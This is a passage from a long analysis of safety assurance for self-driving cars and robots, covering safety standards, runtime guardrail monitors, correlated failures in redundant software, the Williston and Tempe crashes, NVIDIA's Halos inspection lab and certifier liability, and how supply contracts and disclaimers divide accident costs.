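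ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI inside the vehicle. It extends the analysis to the data and the training, including whether the data contain enough people with bicycles at night, whether the labels are correct, and what evidence shows that the trained model meets its safety requirements. Checking the code line by line would not answer these questions, because the model learned its behaviour from examples.

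*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, even together. It recommends adding ISO 5083, which covers the design and testing of automated driving systems, and UL 4600, which covers the safety case. The current edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the driving, but its scope includes what people do to keep the vehicle safe at other times, such as maintenance. A developer cannot satisfy UL 4600 with a good computer alone, because the safety case has to cover the specific vehicle, the roads it drives on and how it is maintained.

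The platform supplier can contribute parts of the safety case but cannot complete it, because it does not choose the roads and usually does not write the driving software. Nobody can promise a perfect result. Koopman, quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, explained that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, which will not be zero.

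### How much a guardrail catches

Judging a path is easier than planning one, and engineers can define and test it more thoroughly. A guardrail can also stay simple while the driving model grows more complicated.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) provides some of the best numbers in favour of monitoring. It tested FAME, a monitor that looks for silent failures, which are wrong outputs from a neural network that produce no error message. In 100 challenging scenarios, the network failed silently 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of them, or 93.5%. In 100 normal scenarios, it raised no false alarms.

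If a driving model makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 hours, a guardrail that stops 29 out of 31 such mistakes would stretch the interval to 155,000 hours. The sample is small, and two misses in 31 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 21%. But even at 21%, the guardrail would prevent almost four out of five serious mistakes, so leaving it out would be hard to justify.

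The evidence on false alarms is weaker. *Taming Silent Failures* calculates with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6%. If a car meets 500 comparable situations a day, a rate of 3.6% would mean 18 needless interventions, and sudden braking on a clear motorway is dangerous. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 situations, a tester would need about 30,000 situations in a row without one. Developers who get too many false alarms are tempted to make the guardrail less sensitive or switch it off.

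A monitor also catches only the kinds of problem its designers equipped it to recognise. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated vehicles that had to complete a route while faults disturbed their planning, with varying traffic and fault timing. With no monitor, 44% of the missions succeeded. With a monitor that looked ahead for driving dangers but had no information about the mission, 48% succeeded, a difference within the margin of error, and the monitor detected none of the mission faults. Another monitor, which checked the mission but only the vehicle's current state, detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, yet the success rate stayed at 44%. The paper's own design did consistently better by rejecting commands that would lead to trouble later. Detecting a fault is of little use if the warning comes too late to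 change the outcome, so a buyer needs to know how much a monitor improves outcomes as well as its detection rate.

Some monitors, including the camera check in the forklift example, look for unfamiliar input instead. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors that measure how far a driving model's internal state is from those seen in training, and warns that this score is not a probability of failure. A bright pink lorry is unusual but easy to avoid, while a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk may be common in the training data and still easy to miss, so such a monitor could fail to raise an alarm in the more dangerous case. The audit therefore tests whether the model makes more errors when its internal state is unusual, and whether a monitor with access to that state predicts errors better than a strong monitor without it. A developer should ask for the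 same comparison before paying for the access.

Guardrails that check a planned path can also fail because they have to predict where everyone else will go, and *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that an end-to-end planner does not guarantee accurate predictions. In case B, a guardrail that also predicts that the pedestrian will wait at the kerb will find nothing wrong with the path. The paper proposes a monitor that learns which of a planner's paths tend to end in collisions and brakes when it detects one. It tests the monitor in simulations where braking changes what happens next, which is a better test than replaying recordings because it shows whether a warning prevents the crash. But because the monitor learns from examples, it may also struggle with scenes unlike them.

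### Whether redundant software fails independently

NVIDIA advertises the combination of a classical stack and an end-to-end model as diverse. The two are meant to make different mistakes. If each failed in one scene out of 500 and the failures were independent, both would fail in one scene out of 250,000.

But some scenes are hard for every stack. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each stack fails in 10% of those and in 0.1% of the easy ones. Each stack then fails in about 0.2% of all scenes, or one in 500, as before. The chance that both fail in a hard scene is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Since 1% of scenes are hard, the two stacks fail together in about one scene out of 10,000, which is 25 times as often as the simple calculation suggests. This can happen even if the stacks share no code, because the same fog or oddly shaped vehicle can make the task hard for both.

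Two 2026 experiments measured this effect in AI-written programs, though not in driving software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) collected 48 versions of one program from AI coding agents and ran them on the same inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most versions never failed, so the overlap came from a minority. The groups that failed on the same inputs included versions from different agents and in different programming languages, so using tools from different makers does not guarantee different mistakes.

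*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested voting among several AI-written versions of a program. Voting helped, but less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. Each of the twelve language models in the study benefited more from being combined with other models than with copies of itself. One pair of weak models got worse when more versions voted. Pairs of strong models were the most reliable overall but gained only moderately from voting.

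For driving, the evidence is less direct. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) changed the behaviour of one vehicle, the "attacker", in recorded traffic scenes to create dangers that prompt braking could avoid. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the altered scenes than in the originals. A reactive planner, a simpler type, failed in 8% of the altered scenes and 1% of the originals. Seven of its eight failures were collisions with the attacker in which the planner was at fault. The failure rate also depends on how the tester sets up the danger. In 64 scenes with a braking car ahead, one learned planner failed 42% of the time, against 13% when the scene generator used its default setting.

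All three planners got worse when the scenes got harder, as in the invented example above. But a buyer of parallel stacks needs to know how often two planners fail in the same scene, and separate failure rates cannot show that. Researchers are still working out how to measure joint failures in perception. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two new metrics for groups of object detectors and uses them to compare possible combinations. In the meantime, a developer can simply run both stacks on the same difficult scenes and count the joint failures. The test should include scenes with blocked or dirty sensors, since one splash of mud can blind two stacks that use the same cameras.

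### Williston, 2016: a limit that the supplier had stated

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across its path on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver died. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed. Mobileye had supplied the camera chip and the software that interpreted the images.

After the crash became public, Mobileye said that the automatic emergency braking of the time was designed to avoid rear-end collisions, not to react to a vehicle crossing from the side. It expected to add detection for some crossing traffic from 2018. Tesla replied that its own engineers had designed Autopilot, using many components from inside and outside the company. It said that since January 2016 the car had been able to brake for anything blocking the road ahead, provided that the radar also indicated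 an obstacle. In this crash, according to Tesla, the trailer's high white side and a radar signal like that of an overhead road sign had kept the brakes from activating.

The two statements are compatible. Mobileye described the limits of the function it sold, and Tesla described a system that was meant to go beyond them. When a developer extends a supplier's function to a new situation, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover that situation, so the developer has to produce its own.

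The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found in its 2017 report that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path. The system did not brake or warn the driver. This was a shortfall in the intended functionality, so a more reliable chip would not have helped.

The board named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause. In 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The board also criticised Tesla's design for letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot on roads Tesla did not intend it for. Limits were stated for the braking function and in the instructions for Autopilot, but the car did not enforce either.

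### Tempe, 2018: a guardrail switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it.

According to the safety board's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because it worried about false alarms. At 39 miles per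 hour, the speed at impact, a car travels about 17 metres in a second.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. One reason was that the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the result deserves some caution, but it is strong evidence for guardrails. A much simpler system that worked separately from Uber's software would probably have saved her life. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

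The board concluded that the probable cause was that the supervising employee was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its test staff as contributing factors.

The component suppliers quickly distanced themselves from Uber. According to The Verge's *Nvidia further distances itself from Uber in wake of fatal self-driving crash*, an executive of Velodyne, which made the laser sensor, suggested that the sensor could detect the pedestrian and that the flaw was in Uber's software. The board's timeline broadly supports this, since the car detected Herzberg in plenty of time. Business Standard's *Uber does not use its self-driving processing solution* reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Uber did not use NVIDIA DRIVE and developed its own sensing and driving technology. Uber did use NVIDIA's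 graphics processors, but an Uber spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that they were only the standard ones.

NVIDIA had sold Uber a general-purpose chip with no guardrail and no assumptions about pedestrians, so Uber's crash is not evidence for or against the DRIVE platform. Volvo's position was closer to that of a platform supplier today, because it had provided a working safety function that Uber turned off.

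### What a supplier can promise

Some promises a supplier can make outright, because they concern its own work:

- It followed a stated development process for a named version of the product.
- The product it delivers matches its specification.
- The safety manual states the assumptions on which the safety claims depend.

Others hold only on conditions that the developer must meet:

- The hardware will have no more than a stated rate of dangerous failures, if the developer respects the limits on heat and power and the vehicle responds to fault reports in time.
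- The platform can support a SIL 3 or ASIL D function, if the rest of the chain from sensor to actuator qualifies too.
- A crash in one program will not spread to another, if the developer configures the operating system as the manual prescribes.
- A guardrail will catch a stated share of certain dangerous paths, if the sensors and traffic resemble those in the tests.
- A software update will preserve all of this, if the developer runs it in a configuration that the supplier has tested.

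And some promises are beyond any supplier of a platform:

- The finished vehicle will be acceptably safe on roads that the developer chooses.
- The guardrail will catch every dangerous path, including one that rests on a wrong prediction about a pedestrian.
- Two driving programs will never make the same mistake.
- The developer will leave the safety functions switched on.

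## What certificates and inspections attest

A developer can rarely check a supplier's promises itself, because it does not see the supplier's source code or test records. Suppliers therefore pay outside bodies to examine their work, and show customers the resulting certificates. But "certified" can refer to the way a company works, to one part or to a whole machine, and a certificate for one does not cover the others. Five kinds of attestation matter for self-driving cars and robots:

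| Attestation | Who issues it | What they examine | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified development process | A certification body | The company's procedures for design, testing and changes, and whether staff follow them | Whether a particular product contains errors |
| Certified part | A certification body | One version of a chip or program, with its failure rates, tests and safety manual | The machine around the part, and later versions |
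| Inspected integration | An inspection body, which may belong to the supplier | Whether the developer built the part into its product as the manual requires | Everything in the product outside the agreed inspection |
| Certified finished system | A certification body | The complete safety function or machine, for a stated use | Other uses, later changes and hazards outside the standard |
| Legal approval, where the law requires it | A public authority, or a private body with government authorisation | Whether the machine meets the legal requirements for sale or road use | Who pays after an accident |

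NVIDIA's product brief for Halos lists ISO 26262 certificates from TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, for NVIDIA's product life cycle process and for DriveOS 6.0, the predecessor of Halos Core. A sound process makes errors less likely, but a programmer can follow every procedure and still write the faulty update in case D.

Certificates also differ in how long they last. Under TÜV Rheinland's *Testing and Certification Regulations (TCR)*, a process certificate lasts three years, with an audit at least every 12 months. A product certificate without the company's conformity mark lasts at most five years. An inspection certificate has no expiry date, because it records only what the inspectors found at the time. If a manufacturer changes a certified product, the certificate lapses automatically, and the manufacturer must commission a new evaluation to have the product certified again. Under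 such rules, the update in case D would have left the platform without a valid certificate until the certifier had evaluated the new version. A developer should therefore compare the version on the certificate with the software its fleet runs.

One company may also issue two attestations for the same machine. For example, TÜV Rheinland can put its own test mark on an EU type-examination certificate, which concerns the legal requirements for certain products. The mark covers only the technical standards that the testers applied, not compliance with EU law.

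### The Halos inspection lab

The NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks whether other companies' products work correctly with Halos. In June 2026 it had 43 member companies, according to NVIDIA, including the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the forklift maker KION.

ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the lab in January 2025. According to ANAB (2026), accreditation verifies that the lab meets international requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. ANAB does not inspect the cars or robots. The accreditation at first covered vehicles, and ANAB (2025) announced an extension to factory robots, forklifts, humanoids, surgical machines and tractors.

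ANAB's scope document divides the lab's work into 11 fields, and in all of them the inspectors review documents. In nine fields, they compare the product with NVIDIA's own manuals and requirements, which are based on public standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. In the other two, AI safety and vehicle regulation, they use international standards and UN rules directly.

The inspectors therefore mostly check whether a developer followed NVIDIA's instructions. In case C, they could have compared the manual's temperature limit with the developer's heat calculations and objected before anyone built the car. But if the calculations were too optimistic, the documents would look fine and the computer would still overheat. In case B, the developer broke no condition in the manual, so this review would probably have found nothing wrong.

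### What "independent" means here

ANAB lists the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body. The types come from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies:

- A Type A body is independent of all the parties. Neither the body nor the company it belongs to may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the kind of item it inspects.
- A Type B body is an in-house unit that inspects only for its own parent organisation.
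- A Type C body may belong to a company that makes or supplies the items, and may also inspect for other companies.

A "second party" has an interest in the product, typically as a buyer or user, while a "third party" has none. TÜV Rheinland's functional safety inspectors, for example, work for a Type A (third-party) body.

ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the global association of accreditation bodies, states that Type A and Type C inspection bodies must meet the same requirements for impartiality and competence, and that only the independence requirements differ. An impartial inspector judges objectively, and an independent one also works for an organisation with no stake in the product. ANAB's accreditation supports NVIDIA's claim to impartiality, but as a Type C body, NVIDIA's lab does not have Type A independence.

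Yet NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the lab's work as "independent inspection". The inspectors are independent of the company whose product they examine, but they work for NVIDIA, which sells the platform inside that product and wrote most of the requirements. NVIDIA's robotics page also lists "third-party inspection services" among the things Halos provides. If that phrase refers to the lab, it contradicts ANAB's classification.

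NVIDIA also calls products that pass the inspection "Halos Certified". It explains that the label covers only the product and requirements inspected, and that final certification by an outside agency "remains a separate assessment". This is accurate, but a buyer who sees only the label could easily mistake it for the final certificate. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, does not let customers use its conformity mark based on an inspection alone.

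A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 replaces the three types of inspection body with two, Type A and "Type non-A". European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, expects this to reduce ambiguity. Non-A bodies must keep inspection separate from the company's other work, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from NATA, the Australian accreditation body. The person who designs or supplies an item generally may not also inspect it. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, gives the publication date as 27 March 2026 and the transition period as three years.

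The Halos lab's current certificate expires on 2 January 2027, and as of early December 2026, the June 2025 scope still seems to be the latest. When the lab moves to the new edition, it will presumably become a Type non-A body, because NVIDIA will still be selling the platform.

### From the lab to final certification

Agility's Digit is a good example of the route from the lab to a final certificate, although in June 2026 most of it was still a plan:

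1. Agility asks the lab to inspect how it has built Halos into Digit. The inspectors hold an opening meeting and hand over their checklists.
2. In a series of audits, they review Digit's safety software, AI components and protection against hackers. The standards include IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related controls of machines. Each audit ends with a list of open points.
3. The lab issues an inspection report and an inspection certificate.
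4. Agility takes both to an outside certifier. NVIDIA names six, including TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions.
5. The certifier carries out its own assessment. At TÜV Rheinland, the main inspection includes checking the failure-rate figures, testing the product under climatic, mechanical and electrical stress, and examining the safety manual, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Functional Safety Product Assessments*.
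6. If Digit passes, the certifier issues a certificate and a report that describes its scope and limits.

NVIDIA says all six certifiers "recognize" the Halos lab as part of their certification process. It expects this to save customers a great deal of time because nobody has to evaluate the platform from scratch, but it gives no figures, and the saving depends on how much of the lab's work a certifier accepts. TÜV Rheinland accepts outside test results after a plausibility check if the laboratory is accredited for testing, but the Halos lab is accredited for inspection. Only TÜV Rheinland's own staff can make its certification decisions, and they could accept the lab's report as evidence and still ask for more.

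NVIDIA describes the forklift example as having a "safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland", which probably refers to the concept inspection TÜV Rheinland carries out while a manufacturer is still specifying its product. At that point, inspectors can ask whether it is acceptable in principle to mute a forklift's onboard safety system, and what should happen if a camera fails. They cannot yet measure how often the cameras in a particular warehouse miss a worker who walks into the trailer. A warehouse that installs the system must still have the finished installation assessed.

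### The case for and against supplier inspection

NVIDIA's engineers know the platform, including its confidential details, better than any outsider, so they may notice a wrongly configured fault report that a general certifier would miss. The lab can also prevent repeated work. It had 23 members working only on robotics in June 2026, and if each hired a certifier to study the same chip and operating system, most of that effort would be duplicated. ILAC accepts Type C as an alternative in sectors where most potential inspectors already work with the items, which may well describe new AI computers. NVIDIA also has a reason to be strict, since a serious accident could damage the whole platform's reputation.

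The main objection is that NVIDIA has a conflict of interest: it benefits when its customers' products reach the market, and an inspector who rejects a product delays a customer. ISO/IEC 17020 forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences the results, which removes the most direct incentive to pass products. It does less about mistaken assumptions that inspectors share with NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's manual sets a temperature limit too high, inspectors who judge products against the manual will pass every product that repeats the error.

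Outside certifiers also face pressure, because the manufacturer usually pays their fees. ILAC notes that Type A status does not remove every risk to impartiality. But an outside certifier has less reason to defend the platform than NVIDIA does. NVIDIA's lab is therefore a useful check on integration, as long as someone outside NVIDIA also examines the platform and the finished machine.

Documents can also be wrong, incomplete or dishonest. A reviewer who never sees the product has to find the problem from the documents alone. A dispute over breast implants shows what can happen when inspectors miss it.

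### The legal weight of certificates

TÜV Rheinland's advertising claim that its test mark "reduces your liability" is true only up to a point in American law. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 are voluntary standards, and courts generally treat compliance with such a standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care or chose a reasonable design. Compliance is not a complete defence, because a jury may decide that the standard was too weak or that the product was defective anyway.

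In case A, the supplier could present a certificate for its computer. But certifiers evaluate a sample, so if the cause was a manufacturing defect in one chip, the certificate would be weak evidence about that chip. In case C, the conditions attached to the certificate would help show what the developer did wrong.

An injured person may also sue the certifier. TÜV Rheinland's regulations bar third parties from making claims under its contract with the manufacturer, but this may not protect it from negligence claims. French courts have held TÜV Rheinland liable to patients who had no contract with it.

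Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, made the patients' breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland had certified the implants as a notified body, a private organisation authorised to check products under EU law. It argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015).

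French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was liable over the PIP breast implants. A court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that reversal in 2018, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the company to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or about €39 million, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Individual awards could be higher, and averaged €16,555 in one group of 13, according to victims' lawyers cited in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that the company had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

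The decisive evidence was in PIP's accounts, which showed that the manufacturer had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. PIP had not hidden these figures, and the auditors had access to them. The Cour de cassation (2023) ruled that the figures justified an unannounced visit to the factory. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation (2023) also limited how far back liability could reach. The lower court had blamed the certifier for certified sales from April 2001, although it had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004.

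A German patient lost a similar claim. She argued that TÜV Rheinland had made only eight visits in ten years, all announced, and had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants (Simmons & Simmons, *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*). The EU Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies exist to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them directly (Palmer and Campbell, *Defective medical devices*, 2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim for €40,000 (DW, *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants*, 2017). Whether a certifier has to pay can therefore depend on the country.

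NVIDIA's lab is in a different legal position because it serves its partners privately and does not act as a notified body. But the French reasoning could apply to a document review if a court found that the lab owed a duty to the people the product might injure. Suppose the supplier in case C ran a similar lab, and the developer's documents showed a compartment hotter than the manual allows. If the lab had passed the design, the pedestrian could argue that its inspectors were careless, and the developer could argue that the supplier knew about the heat and did not object.

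## How contracts divide the risk

A certificate helps a buyer judge a platform, but it does not commit the supplier to pay if the platform fails. The supplier and the developer agree in their contract who will pay, usually long before any accident. They can divide the cost in almost any way they like, so the company that caused an accident may pay very little of it.

### Warranties, caps, indemnities and insurance

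Most of the division depends on four kinds of clause:

- A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that a computer will report memory faults within 100 milliseconds.
- A liability cap limits how much one company can claim from the other, often to a fixed sum or to a year's fees.
- An indemnity, the promise to cover another company's losses or legal claims, often includes the cost of lawyers.
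- An insurance clause requires a company to buy a stated amount of cover. It may also have to name the other company as an "additional insured", who can then claim on the policy directly.

Much of the supplier's risk depends on how broad its warranty is. Unless the seller excludes them, American sales law adds warranties that the product is fit for its ordinary use ("merchantability") and that it suits a special purpose for which the buyer relied on the seller's judgement. Miller Canfield's *Structuring Contract Provisions for Risks Arising from Automated Driving Systems*, a law firm's guide for the car industry, advises established suppliers to avoid both warranties for parts that have not been fully tested, and to promise only that the part matches the agreed specification. In case B, a supplier with such a contract could reply that its guardrail met the specification, which did not cover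 a pedestrian who does not wait.

Long supply chains can also leave a company in the middle owing more than it can recover. Suppose a carmaker buys a driving computer from a parts firm, which buys the chip from a chip company. The parts firm has agreed to cover up to $50 million of the carmaker's losses, but its contract with the chip company lets it recover only $1 million. If the chip is at fault, the parts firm may lose $49 million over a component it did not design. As one remedy, Miller Canfield suggests that the carmaker negotiate directly with the chip company and hire the parts firm only to fit the chip. The carmaker, which chose the new technology, would then be responsible for agreeing with the chip company on how to divide the risk.

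For robotaxis, the guide proposes that the carmaker be responsible for the base vehicle, the robotaxi company for the driving system, and the installer for the installation. It also recommends that they agree in advance on who pays for a recall and what proof a company needs to claim those costs.

### NVIDIA's published terms

Under its January 2024 automotive software development licence, NVIDIA lets customers use its software only to develop and test their own systems. They may drive test vehicles with it but need a separate agreement to put it into production products. Production versions of the DRIVE operating system, and a kit for ASIL D development, may also require a paid addendum.

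The safety clause applies unless NVIDIA has explicitly warranted that the software complies with automotive safety standards. Under it, the customer accepts that the software "is not designed or tested" for uses, including autonomous vehicles, in which a failure could injure or kill someone. The customer is "solely responsible" for building in enough safety and redundancy. NVIDIA provides the software as is, with all faults, and limits its total liability to five US dollars.

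This is compatible with NVIDIA's advertising for Halos, because a development licence covers software that engineers are still trying out, and NVIDIA allows for a safety warranty in another document. A developer that wants to rely on an ASIL D rating should check that its own contract contains that warranty, because a certificate on NVIDIA's website may not count as a warranty.

The customer must also indemnify NVIDIA for claims arising from use outside the licence or against its terms. One term forbids using NVIDIA's AI products to provide anything that presents "a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", which, taken literally, includes every car. A court would probably give more weight to the clause that expressly permits test vehicles, but a careful developer would ask NVIDIA to clear up the conflict.

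Customers are also responsible for testing every update they install, and they must switch versions within a reasonable time if NVIDIA asks in writing. If a production contract kept both provisions, the developer in case D could have to install the faulty update and then face the argument that its own tests should have caught the delay.

NVIDIA's (2024) test-and-evaluation terms for IGX, its robot computer, contain a broader indemnity. The customer must cover claims related to any product that was developed with the software or uses it, even if the customer has complied with the licence. Such terms matter to robot makers because Halos Core for robots is still in early access. NVIDIA supplies production versions of the IGX software through AI Enterprise, a paid software package.

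The general terms for AI Enterprise are the closest of the three to a production contract. NVIDIA warrants for 30 days that the product will substantially match its documentation. If it does not, NVIDIA may repair it, replace it, or end the licence and refund unused fees. NVIDIA promises to defend customers against claims that its products infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets, but not against injury claims. The customer must defend NVIDIA against third-party claims over any product that uses the software.

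| | Automotive development licence | IGX test terms | AI Enterprise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production use | Only under a separate agreement | No | Yes |
| Safety-critical use | Not designed or tested for it, unless NVIDIA gives an explicit safety warranty | Not tested or certified for it | Not tested or certified for it |
| Outside claims the customer must cover | Those from use that breaks or exceeds the licence | Those related to any product that uses the software | Those related to any product that uses the software |
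| Warranty of performance | None | None | 30 days |
| Cap on NVIDIA's liability | $5 | $5 | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

The AI Enterprise cap applies to both companies. If a robot maker paid $200,000 for the software in the year before an accident, neither side would normally owe the other more than $200,000, however badly someone was hurt. But the cap does not apply to violations of the section that lists the customer's restrictions, and that section also includes a sentence making the customer solely responsible for safety. NVIDIA could therefore argue that a robot maker with inadequate safety features is liable to it without any cap. The robot maker would presumably answer that the sentence only describes who does what. It would be safer for both companies to settle this point before signing.

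All three documents are standard forms, so they show NVIDIA's opening position but not the terms that Mercedes-Benz or Uber agreed to. A carmaker that orders computers for tens of thousands of cars can negotiate, and probably gets a longer warranty and a much higher cap.

### What is public about production contracts

Companies rarely publish negotiated contracts. NVIDIA treats the terms of its development licence as confidential, although anyone can download them. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they may black out details that are not material and that they treat as private.

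Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes a redacted copy of one such contract, its production agreement with Uber for the robotaxi described in the first section. Uber and its fleet operators committed to buy at least 20,000 modified Gravity cars over six years if Lucid meets conditions on quality and delivery. In April 2026, the two companies signed a second agreement for at least 25,000 midsize robotaxis.

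The first agreement defines the "ADS Hardware" separately from Nuro's driving software. The hardware includes the lidars, radars, cameras and graphics processors, with the software embedded in them. Under the contract, Lucid's subcontractors include its parts suppliers at any level of the supply chain, but not Nuro.

A company is normally responsible to its customer for its subcontractors' work. If Lucid buys the NVIDIA computer for these cars, Uber would probably claim against Lucid for a hardware fault like the one in case A, and Lucid would then claim against NVIDIA. For a wrong prediction by the driving software, as in case B, Uber would need rights against Nuro under some other agreement. Responsibility for an operating system such as Halos Core is less clear. It is not Nuro's work, so it probably belongs with the hardware as "associated software", but two companies might well disagree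 about that with $10 million at stake.

Lucid must also build the cars to reference specifications for adapting the Gravity to automated driving. If a specification called for too little cooling for the computer, the computer could overheat even though Lucid built the car as promised. The dispute would then be about who wrote the specification, which is why Miller Canfield tells companies to document who is responsible for the design before production starts.

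### The $10 million claim under an invented contract

Suppose the developer in the four test cases has paid the pedestrian her full $10 million. Its contract requires the platform supplier to indemnify it, up to $2 million, for claims caused by the platform's failure to meet its specification. The developer also carries $5 million of liability insurance.

In case A, the computer did not meet its specification, so the indemnity applies. The insurer pays $5 million, the supplier pays $2 million, and the developer pays the remaining $3 million. The supplier bears only a fifth of the cost, even though its computer caused the accident.

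The same contract gives different results in the other cases:

| Case | Does the indemnity apply? | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: computer fault | Yes | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| B: guardrail approves a dangerous path | Probably not, if the guardrail met its specification | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| C: computer mounted in a hot compartment | No, because the developer broke the manual's conditions | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
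| D: faulty update | Only if the contract treats updates as part of the platform | $2 million or $0 | $5 million | $3 million or $5 million |

The outcome in Case D depends on a definition that the negotiators may have given little attention. Legal costs can also change the figures. If the $2 million cap includes the developer's legal fees, and those come to $600,000, only $1.4 million remains for damages.

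An insurer that has paid a claim may also seek money from the supplier, because it can usually take over its customer's right to recover from whoever caused the loss (subrogation). If the insurer collected the supplier's $2 million in case A, the developer would have to pay $5 million instead of $3 million. Many American states let the insured company recover its whole loss first, but the policy may provide otherwise. Some contracts include a waiver of subrogation, which prevents the insurer from claiming against the supplier.

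Suppose the supplier goes bankrupt before it pays, and the developer becomes one of many creditors. If they receive ten cents on the dollar, the $2 million indemnity yields $200,000, and the developer's own share in case A rises from $3 million to $4.8 million. A higher cap would not help much, since a $5 million indemnity would still yield only $500,000. It would help more if the supplier had named the developer as an additional insured on its own policy, because the developer could then claim from the supplier's insurer, which is still solvent. When the supplier is a young company that owns little besides its safety software, a buyer should probably care more about the additional-insured clause than about the size of the cap.

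If the developer goes bankrupt instead, the pedestrian has a strong reason to sue the supplier, which the $2 million cap may not protect at all.

### Why a disclaimer does not bind the pedestrian

In its development licence, NVIDIA states that it will not be liable "to you or any third party" for injuries from safety-critical uses. Unlike the customer, an injured pedestrian has not agreed to this disclaimer, and her claim for negligence or product liability does not depend on the contract.

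An injured person must still prove her case against the supplier, and a component supplier has defences that a carmaker lacks. But the supplier cannot use a $5 liability cap as a defence against her claim. European law goes further and forbids companies to exclude product liability towards injured people by contract.

Carmakers' terms with their own customers have the same limit. Tesla's purchase agreement requires buyers to take disputes to private arbitration, according to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo in Florida. Both were bystanders who had bought nothing from Tesla, and their case went to a jury. In 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Tesla's share was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive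 damages.

A disclaimer is much stronger between the companies. American courts generally enforce one if both sides are businesses, the wording is clear and the loss is commercial. The main rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, a sales law that nearly every state has adopted and that courts often apply to software. To exclude the implied warranty of merchantability in a written contract, a seller must use the word "merchantability" and make the passage conspicuous, which is why NVIDIA prints its disclaimers in capital letters. Under the code, a limit on damages is presumed unfair for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial losses.

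If a court enforced the development licence as written, a developer that had paid $10 million to a pedestrian could recover five dollars from NVIDIA, even if NVIDIA's software had caused the accident. The developer might try three arguments:

- Courts generally refuse to protect a company from the consequences of its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, and many add gross negligence.
- If the contract offers only one remedy, such as repair, and the supplier cannot provide it, the buyer may be able to claim ordinary damages. But NVIDIA's cap is a separate clause, and some courts enforce a cap even after the remedy has failed.
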